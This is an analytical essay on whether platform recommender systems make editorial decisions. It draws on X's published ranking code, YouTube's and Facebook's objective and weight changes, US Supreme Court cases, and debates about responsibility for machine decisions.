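# Do recommendation algorithms make editorial decisions?

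## How feeds are ranked and what editors do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all use one to fill their main feeds, and Netflix and Amazon use them to suggest films and products. To rank items, the software gives each one a score for a particular user and sorts them by score. People disagree about whether this amounts to an editorial decision, meaning a choice about what an audience sees, and how prominently, based on a view of what deserves to be shown. Some argue that nobody can edit billions of posts, so automatic ranking can't be editing. Others answer that engineers decide what raises an item's score, and therefore which values the software spreads. Still others think a feed mostly reflects users' own tastes.

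For most of the modern era, editors and producers decided which stories reached the most people. Much of that job has passed to recommender systems, according to *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, an explainer from the American think tank Brookings. The first social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and needed very little software. Chronological feeds work badly on large platforms because frequent posters crowd out everyone else and there is too much to show. By early 2020, users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, so they were unlikely to see a post near the bottom.

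### One post's path to the screen

Large platforms build their recommender systems in much the same way. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, reconstructs the common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A moderation filter removes forbidden items, a quick, rough search cuts the rest to about 500 candidates, a slower model scores them, and a final pass adjusts the order.

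X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can trace how it handles a single post. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces an example reply through the September 2025 version, from a writer who pays for X's blue checkmark to a viewer who does not follow that writer.

When the viewer opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The rest, including this reply, come from about 35 sources that supply posts by strangers. Filters then remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, and posts the viewer has already seen.

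Other filters moderate content by removing items, labelling them or demoting them (showing them to fewer people) because they break a platform's written standards. Thorburn and colleagues put moderation at the start of the typical system, but in X's code four such filters come after scoring. Where the company has switched them on, they remove posts that Grok, its language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

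Before that, a model predicts 15 things this viewer might do with this reply, such as liking it, answering it or reposting it. This kind of measured behaviour is called engagement. The model uses each viewer's data, so its predictions for the same reply differ from person to person, which is called personalisation. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, which sets how much that behaviour counts, and adds up the results to get the reply's score. With the default settings in the published code, the reply then loses a quarter of its score because the viewer does not follow its writer, and a quarter of what remains because it is a reply, leaving about 56% of the original score.

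Last, the software puts the timeline together, inserting advertisements and suggested accounts among the posts. Many platforms also re-order the list at this point for variety. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts by the same author.

Nobody outside X can tell how the reply would fare, because the published code sets all 30 weights to zero and the company keeps the real values private. X has since rewritten the system. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) reports that a model based on Grok now makes the predictions, and that its engineers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The stages look similar to the earlier ones: a pool, filters, a weighted sum of predicted actions, a step that ranks repeated posts by one author lower, and a last filter for spam and violence. No stage in either version requires anyone at X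 to read the reply, but people chose the 48-hour limit and wrote the two deductions.

### What a newspaper editor does

An editor picks a few stories from the many that reporters and agencies supply, puts them in order, and decides which go at the top of the page. At *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch business newspaper, editors highlight five articles at the top of the website. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports that they changed this selection about twelve times a day during the month studied. Editors also set policy, such as when to name a suspect or how much celebrity news to run. They answer for the result to readers, the owner and sometimes a court.

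That job suggests four possible tests of whether something else counts as an editorial decision:

- Someone selects. There is more material than the audience can take in, and a person or an organisation picks what the audience will see.
- The selection turns on content. What is in the item makes the difference, and not only its age or its length.
- The selection rests on a view of what deserves showing. An editor who leads with a dry budget story, knowing that a footballer's divorce would draw more readers, acts on such a view.
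- Someone controls the selection, and others can hold that person or organisation to account for it.

Much of the dispute arises because people apply different tests. If selection alone counts as editing, almost everything is edited, including a shop window. The content test is stricter, and a chronological feed fails it because the software uses only the follow list and the time of each post. Many systems fall between a chronological feed and a newspaper. *What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) compares systems by how much they rely on the content of items and how much on the behaviour those items produce. The Factual, a news recommender, is at one extreme because it ranks articles by their tone and by the reliability of their publisher, author and sources, and ignores popularity. TikTok's For You feed is near the other because it favours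 the videos most likely to keep people in the app. A TikTok video's content still affects its rank, but only through how viewers respond to it, and it is debatable whether that is enough to pass the content test.

### Deciding about one story and deciding about all of them

An editor who moves a flood report to the top of the home page makes an item-level decision, which concerns one particular article. The same editor may have decided months earlier that every weather report leaves the home page after a day. That rule-level decision applies even to articles that nobody had written yet, and the editor never has to read them.

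The recommender systems that news organisations run are full of rules that limit what they may show. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Seven of the nine personalise at least part of what they offer. Twelve of the 15 people brought up these "business rules", and one data scientist said the team had written theirs with the editors.

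Some of these rules are similar to the flood example. One organisation's weather stories expire after a fixed time, which editors control. Another does not want to promote a political persuasion, so a rule removes political titles from the row of suggestions its software bases on something the user liked. Even a "most read" box depends on a similar decision, because somebody has to choose the period over which it counts readers' clicks. An engineer pointed out that if the box covers the past 24 hours, the top article at four in the afternoon is yesterday's favourite.

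Some problems with the rules also show up only in particular cases. One recommender linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day because the two texts covered related subjects. Editors told the team that the pairing might be inappropriate. Kareem and colleagues found that mistakes like this one can lead to new rules. Some teams now show editors the system's output on internal dashboards so that they can catch bad pairings.

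These organisations also worry about who is responsible for the output. One engineer, whose employer chooses its words about Gaza very carefully, did not want a language model writing summaries unsupervised, because it is "easier to hold people accountable than it is with a chatbot". Another organisation tried personalised recommendations for six months and then removed them. Its engineer thought they went against the organisation's ethos and preferred every reader to get the same newspaper. Kareem and colleagues spoke mostly to technical staff, in Europe and North America, so this is the engineers' account of how much editors decide, and editors might give a different one.

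A ranking rule can favour some kinds of article as well as exclude others. *Het Financieele Dagblad* wanted its readers to get timely, fresh news, so Lu and colleagues added a re-ranking step to the recommender to favour it. Readers shifted towards fresher articles, and the system predicted their clicks at least as accurately as before.

It is fairly easy to call all this editing, because editors helped shape the rules, the rules serve the publication's stated values, and the software works on material that the publisher made or commissioned. Stray and colleagues call such a pool of items closed, and contrast it with the open pools of Facebook and X, where anyone with an account can add an item. At a newspaper, people have done much of the editing before the recommender starts, whereas on X nobody has commissioned the posts and the ranking software does most of the selecting.

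### An editor and an algorithm on the same page

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes a field experiment that compared editors with an algorithm on one of the largest news sites in Germany, an advertising-funded outlet with over 20 million visitors a month. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. Editors kept about 80 articles on the home page at any time and chose their order. Each time a visitor arrived, the site randomly showed one of two versions of the page. One used the editors' order, which was the same for everybody. The other kept the top three articles in place but let an algorithm fill the fourth slot with an article from further down. The algorithm used the visitor's past clicks and what other people were reading that day to estimate which category of article the visitor was most likely to click on, then moved up an article from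 that category, typically by ten places.

On average, the fourth slot drew 1.1% fewer clicks under the algorithm than under the editors. But about a fifth of the sample visited only once, so the algorithm had no history for them. When the economists compared sessions of the same visitor, the algorithm drew about 4% more clicks. Its advantage depended heavily on data. The editors did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits, the two performed about equally at around five, and the algorithm drew 18.5% more clicks from a reader with fifty. It lost its advantage on days with surprising news and during a week when a coding bug cut off fresh personal data. Readers also spread their clicks over fewer topics under the algorithm.

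The published version of *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024, *Management Science*) calculates that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. More experienced editors also did better than less experienced ones, according to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023), a summary for Carnegie Mellon University.

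The experiment supports only a limited conclusion, because it measured success by clicks, which the algorithm was built to maximise. The economists reply, fairly, that editors of a site funded by advertising also watch the click figures, and that the kinds of article they favour for the home page are the kinds that draw readers. But the algorithm controlled a single slot, which received about 3% of the site's clicks, and it could choose only among articles that editors had already put on the page. The experiment is good evidence that software can take over one part of an editor's work, predicting what a regular reader will click on, and often do it better, but it did not test whether software can judge what readers ought to see.

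When editors and algorithms choose more independently of each other, they choose different stories. In Apple News, people picked the Top Stories and an algorithm picked the Trending Stories. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) collected stories from both sections for two months for *Auditing News Curation Systems*. The editors drew more evenly on a more diverse set of sources. They also ran more stories about policy and international events, while the algorithm ran more about celebrities and entertainment. The app may have changed since then, so the finding is best read as an example of how much the two can differ.

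### Four questions in the same words

The question "Do recommendation algorithms make editorial decisions?" can mean at least four things, and people often answer it in one sense with an argument that applies to another.

The question can mean whether ranking is in fact a form of editing. This concerns what the software and the people behind it do, so the four tests apply directly. Someone who thinks decisions about the rules are enough to count as editing will tend to say yes, and someone who thinks a person must have looked at the item will say no.

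The question can also be about who is morally responsible for what a feed shows. Here the word "editorial" may matter less than it seems to. A company could be to blame for foreseeable harm from its feed even if nothing it did counted as editing, just as the owner of a badly maintained bridge is to blame when it collapses.

In American courts, whether ranking is an editorial decision is a question about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, and courts have long held that this covers a newspaper's choice of what to print. If ranking is a similar choice, a platform can invoke the amendment against a law that prescribes how it ranks content. A judge has to decide what the amendment protects, which may differ from what a journalist would call editing.

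Section 230, a US provision of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether it also protects a service from lawsuits over harm caused by its own recommendations. A platform therefore has reason to call its feed its own speech when a state tries to regulate it, but other people's speech when an injured user sues.

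## The case that nobody edits at this scale

People who deny that ranking is editing usually start from the volume of material. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users post far more than any staff could read or watch.
2. A screen shows some things before others, so the posts need some order.
3. People can't produce that order, so software has to.
4. An editorial decision needs a person who looks at the item and judges it.
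5. Ranking is therefore not an editorial decision.

Few people defend the whole argument in one place. Companies and judges tend to assert one or two premises and assume the rest. The first two premises are close to obvious, which makes it easy to overlook how much the argument depends on the fourth.

### Facebook, Google and the Supreme Court

In August 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, reportedly said, "We're a tech company, we're not a media company." He explained that Facebook built the tools and produced none of the content. Koene (2016), in *Facebook's algorithms give it more editorial responsibility*, quotes the remark and suggests that the motive was to avoid the media regulation and libel law that publishers face. According to Koene, the platforms argue that their sorting only looks like editorial judgement. They say it is objective because software does it, and that it just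 picks out what users will find helpful.

Zuckerberg's remark proves little, because many editors produce no content. The editor of a poetry anthology may not have written a line of it. Zuckerberg also softened his position fairly soon. In December 2016 he described Facebook as neither a traditional technology company nor a traditional media company. In April 2018 he told Congress that Facebook was responsible for the content on its platform, though he still called it a technology company because, he said, its main activity was having engineers write code.

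Google made a more careful argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to the people most likely to be drawn in by them. Google's lawyers told the Supreme Court that any website with a lot of material has to arrange it, and that search engines and video sites do so by estimating what each user wants. They argued that Section 230 would protect hardly anyone if a court could treat arranging material as separate from publishing it.

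This supports the second and third premises but doesn't fit the conclusion. Google's lawyers insisted that sorting is what publishers do, because the protection they wanted covers publishing.

The Supreme Court came closest to endorsing the scale argument in the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the unanimous ruling against them. In a passage quoted in the case's entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, he wrote that the recommendation algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they match any content with any user who is more likely to view it. Thomas described the companies' relationship with Islamic State as "arm's length, passive, and largely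 indifferent", the same as with their billion-plus other users, and compared them to providers of phone and email services. The Court then left the Section 230 question in *Gonzalez* undecided, because most of that family's claims would fail for the same reason.

People who quote the passage tend to omit the words before it, "As presented here". The case ended before anyone had produced evidence about how the software worked, so Thomas was describing what the families had alleged. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a short opinion that other allegations and a fuller record might lead to a different result. The legal question was also narrow. A company aids and abets an attack only if it consciously takes part in it, and it could edit its feed very carelessly without doing that.

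An "agnostic" algorithm can still use a post's content. According to the same passage, the algorithms allegedly sorted posts using information "found in the content itself". They applied the same procedure to an Islamic State video and a cooking video. That is a kind of neutrality between subjects, but such a procedure can still heavily favour some of them.

### Ninety thousand viewers

The usual illustration of the first premise is YouTube, where users upload 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once would take 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 126,000 employees working five days a week. Ordering each user's feed would be additional work.

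The upload figure of more than 500 hours a minute dates from YouTube's press events in spring 2019, as reported in Tubefilter's *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube* (2019). YouTube was still giving the same number six years later, according to Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025). Before 2019, the reported rate had kept rising. YouTube's *Holy Nyans! 60 hours per minute and 4 billion views a day* (2012) reported growth from 6 hours a minute in 2007 to 60 in January 2012, and by 2015 the figure was 400. It seems more likely that YouTube stopped updating the number than that uploads stopped growing.

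YouTube now reports over 20 million uploads a day, a newer figure that allows a rough check on the 720,000 hours. Together, the two figures imply an average of a little over two minutes per video. Many uploads are very short, so this isn't absurd, but it is low for a site that also carries podcasts and live streams. If the true average were four minutes, the site would need about 167,000 people a day to watch everything instead of 90,000, and the argument would hold equally well.

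The Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limit how platforms moderate and rank posts. The majority treated the curation of Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds as protected speech. Justice Samuel Alito, who did not join that opinion, calculated that each company handles about 1.3 billion times as many bytes a day as there are in an issue of the *New York Times*. He wrote that no human being could review even a tiny fraction of that material, so it is hard to see how anyone could find a shared message in it.

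Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to judge. Alito put an issue of the *Times* at three million bytes, about the size of one phone photo, so by his method a single photo counts for as much as the whole newspaper.

The hours are a better guide. Hiring 126,000 people to watch each YouTube video once would be strange, slow and very expensive, but the task isn't literally "beyond human reading". At an assumed $40,000 a year each, they would cost about $5 billion, and YouTube took in roughly $36 billion from advertising in 2024. Facebook already had about 15,000 people reviewing posts by 2021.

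Human editors could not order the feeds, however. Facebook and YouTube each have over two billion users. If each user opened the app once a day and an editor spent ten minutes arranging what that person would see, each company would need about 42 million editors working eight-hour days. No company could pay that many people, so the third premise holds for feeds of this kind.

The argument that nobody edits at this scale holds only because the feeds are personal. A single front page for a whole country needs a newsroom, not 42 million editors. Apple News, for example, had people pick its Top Stories. The volume of uploads explains why any one feed has to leave out almost everything, but not why every user should get a different feed. Companies chose to personalize feeds, and perhaps they were right to, since many users like the result.

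Counting uploads also exaggerates how much an editor would have to look at, because most videos reach almost nobody. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady and colleagues, 2023) sampled YouTube at random by guessing video addresses and found that the median video had only a few dozen views. A company could have people review only the videos that start to spread. Snap, which runs Snapchat, says it does this for Spotlight, its feed of public videos. Software checks each new submission, and when a video gains more viewers, a human moderator reviews it before it can reach a large audience. These moderators mostly check for violations rather than pick favourites, but they do look at individual videos on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

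### Some order, and this order

The second premise is true, because posts have to appear in some order, even if it is random. It doesn't follow that the particular ranking a platform uses is unavoidable, though people often make that inference. Someone still chooses the ranking, just as someone chooses the speed limit on a town's main street even though the street needs some limit.

Since August 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. TikTok responded by letting Europeans switch off personalisation in the For You feed, which then shows videos popular where they live and around the world. Changing this setting gives the user a different order, while the company, the pool of videos and the volume stay the same.

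A chronological feed also puts posts in an order. Justice Alito gave chronological arrangement as his example of a way to organise other people's speech that expresses nothing, and he may well be right. But it still favours some people, mainly those who post often and those who post when their followers are awake. A company that adopts it has decided on a rule that predictably affects who gets seen.

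The existence of chronological order weakens the scale argument more than it helps it. Software can sort posts by time for billions of people with little computation and without considering their content, so scale did not force any company to use a ranking that does consider content. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that chronological feeds work badly on large platforms, so a company has good reason to want something better. But calling another order "better" requires a view about what users ought to find at the top, and the number of uploads doesn't determine that view.

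Companies have also tended to understate how much human work goes into an automatic ranking. Koene gives an example from the same summer as Zuckerberg's remark, when Facebook dismissed the human editors of its "trending" section after accusations of political bias and handed the job to software. The software promoted several inaccurate or sexually explicit stories, and Facebook's engineers had to start checking its choices. The section was a short list of stories, not a feed for each of two billion people, so the case is little evidence of whether a whole platform could be edited by hand. It does suggest some caution when a company announces that nobody is involved.

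### Judging without looking

The fourth premise, that an editorial decision needs a person who judges the item, is where the argument really succeeds or fails.

A newspaper that edits by rule is an easy counterexample. If an editor decides that the paper will not name children accused of crimes, a junior employee may apply that rule years later to a story the editor will never read. The paper has still made an editorial decision, and the editor made most of it. If a program deleted the names instead of the junior employee, it is hard to see what would be different.

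Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, made the same point in a concurring opinion. She imagined a platform whose staff decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate or take a certain position on a public-health issue, and build an algorithm to find and delete them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects their editorial judgement even if the algorithm removes most of the posts without anyone checking them first, because it is only carrying out their choice.

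So the premise is false as it stands. An editorial decision may need a person to judge a kind of item, but that person doesn't have to see each one. The number of posts then matters little, because a rule can cover two billion as easily as twenty.

Defenders of the scale argument can fall back to a narrower version, which I think is the one worth taking seriously. They might say that writing a rule is an editorial decision only if whoever writes it has some idea of what it will catch. The editor who wrote the rule about children knew what sort of detail would disappear, and Barrett's imagined staff knew which candidate they disliked. If a company sets up a system without knowing what it will favour, the link to anybody's judgement looks much weaker.

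### Criteria that nobody chose

Modern ranking software fits this description quite well. Engineers collect records of what people did, such as whether someone who saw a post liked it, rather than telling the software that a viewer likes videos about trains. The model starts as a large set of more or less arbitrary numbers and predicts the outcome in each record. A training program compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the numbers to make the next one slightly better. After billions of these corrections, the model's predictions are good. The patterns it relies on are spread across all those numbers, and no engineer put them there. X's engineers reported in 2026 that they had removed every hand-designed feature, so even the inputs to that system involve less human choice than before.

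An engineer can therefore say what the model predicts and how the predictions feed into a score, but may have no good explanation for why it gave one particular reply a high chance of a like. Koene responds that the values in the software must come from a designer, or from data that the designer selected. But a designer who selects the clicks of a billion strangers as training data hasn't chosen what those strangers clicked on.

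Alito wrote in *Moody* that algorithms do most of the curating, and that they prioritise content by factors "that the platforms have not revealed and may not even know". He quoted a technology writer who said that even the programmers who build AI models don't really understand why the models reach their decisions. He asked, "Are such decisions equally expressive as the decisions made by humans?", and left the question open.

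His sentence conflates two complaints, that platforms have not revealed their factors and that they may not know them. The first doesn't show whether platforms edit, since newspapers don't publish the minutes of their editorial meetings either. The second is more serious, but people are also bad at explaining their own choices. In a well-known experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. An editor who feels that a story belongs on the front page may not know where the feeling comes from either, but we still consider the choice an editorial decision.

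An editor's hunch is only partly comparable to a model's prediction that a viewer will like a reply, because the hunch, however obscure its origin, is somebody's view that the story deserves the space. If anyone in the system holds such a view about the reply, it must be the people who decided to rank by predictions of that kind. Being unable to explain a single result doesn't show that no such people exist.

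Barrett considered a platform whose owners ask an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content, leaving a large language model to determine what counts as hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then chosen to exclude a point of view. She didn't answer, but she suggested that technology may weaken the connection between what happens to a post and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

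Such a tool might be applied to a post in which a woman repeats a racial insult that a stranger shouted at her on a bus, or one in which a preacher condemns homosexuality in polite language. The owners who typed the word "hateful" have not decided whether it covers either post, and reasonable people would disagree about both. If the owners had given the same instruction to a newly hired letters editor, the editor would have made those decisions, and we would readily attribute them to the newspaper. The language model has no free speech rights of its own, so a court would need to trace the decision back to someone who does.

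How far a decision can be traced back to the owners depends on what they did after typing the word "hateful". *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023) describes one process. Policy staff write a standard and label a small set of examples. The model labels the same examples without seeing the staff's answers. Where the two disagree, the staff ask the model for its reasoning, find the ambiguity in the standard, rewrite it and try again. Owners who work like this have considered the woman on the bus, or a very similar case, and decided what should happen to the post. Owners who only type the word have decided much less. Both have decided that hateful posts should be removed, but only the first group can claim the detailed line between hateful and acceptable as its own. This is one good reason for the answer to vary by platform and by function, as Barrett expected.

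Her example is less hypothetical than it was in 2024. In October 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that Grok would read every post and watch every video on the site, more than 100 million a day, to match them with users. By then, X already had filters that relied on Grok's labels.

That plan also changes the scale argument. When software could only count clicks and match keywords, a company could say that nobody could apply a standard of quality to everything its users posted. If a language model can read all of it, the company can write its standard in ordinary English and have the model apply it to every post. The model may apply the standard badly, and the company may decide that it doesn't want one, but it can't give the volume of posts as the reason for not having one.

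### Whether anyone is left to answer for it

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) gave philosophers a name for the worry that nobody is in charge of such systems. He argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does when they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions, but the maker of one that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can't predict what it will do, even in principle. It would therefore be unjust to blame the maker. The machine can't take the blame either, because it isn't a moral agent. Matthias concluded that a society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

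The argument has some force when applied to a feed. If a teenager's feed places a cruel video third, no engineer knew that it would, and it would be odd to blame one of them for that placement.

Several philosophers have answered Matthias. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) argued that complexity alone never creates a responsibility gap. People decide how to divide responsibility for a technology, and they can make whoever releases a system they can't predict answer for what it does. Daniel Tigard (2021) went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) took a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished blame from the duties to explain oneself to the people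 affected, to answer to the public, and to prevent harm. Software might make it hard to blame anyone for a past event without removing the duty to prevent the next one.

A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, or when. After the first bite nobody accepts that as an excuse, because the owner knows the dog may bite and holds the lead. A company that runs a feed is in a similar position, and is better informed than most dog owners. Although it can't foresee each cruel video its feed will show, it can measure how many the feed shows to teenagers in a month, and it can retrain the model or turn it off. Matthias's argument seems strongest for a machine that acts once, where nobody can watch or stop it, unlike ranking software, which runs all day on the company's own computers.

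These replies are about responsibility for harm, which is not the same as editing, but the same facts count against the claim that nobody decides what a feed favours. In *Taamneh*, Thomas wrote that once the algorithms were running, the companies were at most alleged to have stood back and watched. That may well be a good defence against a charge of aiding terrorists. It is a weaker defence against the claim that they edit, since watching, with the power to step in, is a fair part of an editor-in-chief's job. A company that knows what its feed tends to promote and keeps it that way has made a choice about what its users see, even if it never wrote the criterion down.

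### Harari's editor

The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that people did not make the decisions, but argues in *Nexus* (2024) that the algorithm itself does the editor's job. He thinks a recommendation algorithm has more in common with a newspaper editor than with a printing press, because it picks which posts to show people, whereas a press has no influence on which books it prints.

Harari's main example is Myanmar, where in 2016 and 2017 the army and Buddhist extremists attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country. Facebook was by then the main source of news for many people there, and hatred of the Rohingya spread widely on it. Harari stresses that Facebook's managers did not want to promote this hatred. They gave the software the goal of increasing engagement, and it learned by trial and error that outrage did so. He writes that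 it could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking lessons, but it recommended hate-filled conspiracy theories instead. He answers the objection that software has no mind by arguing that making a decision requires intelligence, meaning the ability to pursue a goal, but not consciousness.

The example calls for caution because nobody has measured how much of the hatred reached people because of Facebook's ranking and how much would have spread anyway through shares, groups and followers. People wrote the posts, and Myanmar's army ran a covert campaign on Facebook with hundreds of staff. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate. That finding is serious, but it doesn't establish what the algorithm contributed.

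The argument also depends on what counts as a "decision". If any goal-directed selection does, then a thermostat makes small decisions about heating. Harari could accept that and say that the feed's decisions are much more complicated and matter far more. By the tests in the previous section, though, the software doesn't qualify as an editor in its own right. It selects, and content affects what it selects. But it is doubtful that it acts on a view of what deserves to be shown, since by Harari's own account it selected for engagement and would have shown cooking lessons just as readily if they had worked better. Nor can anyone hold it to account, because it can't apologise, pay damages or explain itself to a Rohingya family, although its owners can retrain or delete it.

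Even if Harari is right, the company would be like a newspaper owner who has appointed an editor, told the editor to chase sales and stopped reading the paper. Such owners are usually still criticised, and they can still dismiss the editor. Harari himself criticises technology executives who blame their users, and he has said in interviews that companies should be liable for what their algorithms promote, though not for what users post. The company still sets the goal, owns the machine and sees the results, so the argument doesn't justify speaking of its software as a third party outside its control, even if talk of algorithms making decisions could make that easier.

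The Myanmar case poses another problem for the scale argument. Facebook had roughly 18 million users in the country by 2018. According to *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a 2018 Reuters investigation, the company had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. After the killings and much criticism, it hired about a hundred by the end of 2018. A hundred people can't read everything that 18 million users write, but they can tell a company what its feed is promoting, and Facebook could have afforded them in 2015.

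## The case that engineers' choices make ranking a kind of editing

People who think ranking is editing look for the decision in the software's settings. Before software can rank anything, someone has to give it an objective, choose which behaviours it predicts and how much each one counts, pick the records it learns from, and tell it what to leave out. Then, whenever an engineer proposes a change, someone has to decide whether to launch it. The argument goes like this:

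1. A ranking system can't run until people have made these choices.
2. Different choices put different kinds of posts at the top, even if the users and the posts stay the same.
3. The people who choose could choose otherwise, and they can find out roughly what each choice favours.
4. They choose on some view of what a good feed contains.
5. Choosing what kinds of material an audience sees, on a view of what deserves showing, is an editorial decision at the level of rules.
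6. Setting up a ranking system is therefore an editorial decision.

A judge rejected this argument in August 2026, but its first two premises are hard to deny. Simple arithmetic is enough to show why.

### The puppy and the swimming pool

Most large platforms combine their predictions in a weighted sum, as X does. Engineers call the formula a value function, and in its simplest form it looks like this:

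score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Take an invented example. Post A is a photo of a neighbour's puppy, and post B complains that the council is closing a swimming pool. The model makes these predictions for one user:

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (puppy) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
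| Post B (pool) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, the puppy post ranks first. If the company raises the weight of a comment to 15 and of a share to 5, the puppy post scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30 and the pool post scores 0.04 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.84. The pool post now ranks first, although no one has read either post and the model's predictions haven't changed.

Both posts have the same chance of a share, so the share weight doesn't affect their order. The puppy post's chance of a like is 0.06 higher and its chance of a comment is 0.04 lower, so the pool post ranks first when a comment counts for more than one and a half likes. The engineer who sets the weights has no opinion about these two posts, but the same weights determine the order of millions of similar pairs, and they move the posts people argue about up or down as a group.

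Real value functions have more terms. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified one from Thorburn and colleagues, which gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. The function also subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the post is low-quality news, and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. The subtracted terms describe the account or the post, not what the user will do. Someone has to decide what counts as "low-quality news" before a model can estimate how likely a post is to qualify.

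### Clicks, watch time, satisfaction

YouTube has changed its objective, the quantity its system tries to maximise, at least twice. Until 2012 it favoured the videos people were most likely to click. According to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this made clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised ones, ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which counts a video abandoned after a minute as one minute and an unopened video as zero.

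In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote that views immediately fell by 20% after the switch to watch time. The company accepted the drop because it thought watch time was a better sign that viewers were getting something of value.

But people can spend an hour on something and wish they hadn't. YouTube therefore started asking some viewers to give videos they had watched one to five stars. Goodrow explained that only time spent on videos the viewer gave four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

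Each objective reflects a different idea of what makes a video worth recommending: that people open it, stay with it, or are glad they watched it. No amount of click data can show that being glad matters more than clicking. A sceptic could reply that YouTube always wanted users who come back and see more advertisements, and just found better ways to predict that. There is probably a lot of truth in this. But if a newspaper owner who wants only profit tries scandal, then long investigations, then gardening advice, the paper's content still changes greatly each time.

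The choice of training data matters too. In a 2016 passage that Narayanan quotes, YouTube's researchers explained that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had far more records of watching. A finished video counted as a success. So if a historian sat through a film denying the moon landings in order to rebut it, the model would have been trained as if historians enjoyed such films.

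### Thirty likes for a reshare

In January 2018 Facebook changed its weights with the stated aim of showing users more posts from friends and family and fewer from media outlets and brands. Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Facebook introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which was a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

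Narayanan points out that the adjustment for closeness should have been unnecessary, because if users engaged more with their friends' posts, the model would have learned that from their behaviour. Engineers had a reason to add a bonus by hand only if they wanted users to see more of these posts than ranking by engagement alone would show. That preference is quite close to an editor's view of what deserves to be shown, although it concerned who was posting rather than what they wrote.

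The weights also had effects that Facebook had not publicised. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and comments were in the same category as reshares. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he acknowledges that nobody can know without more leaked documents.

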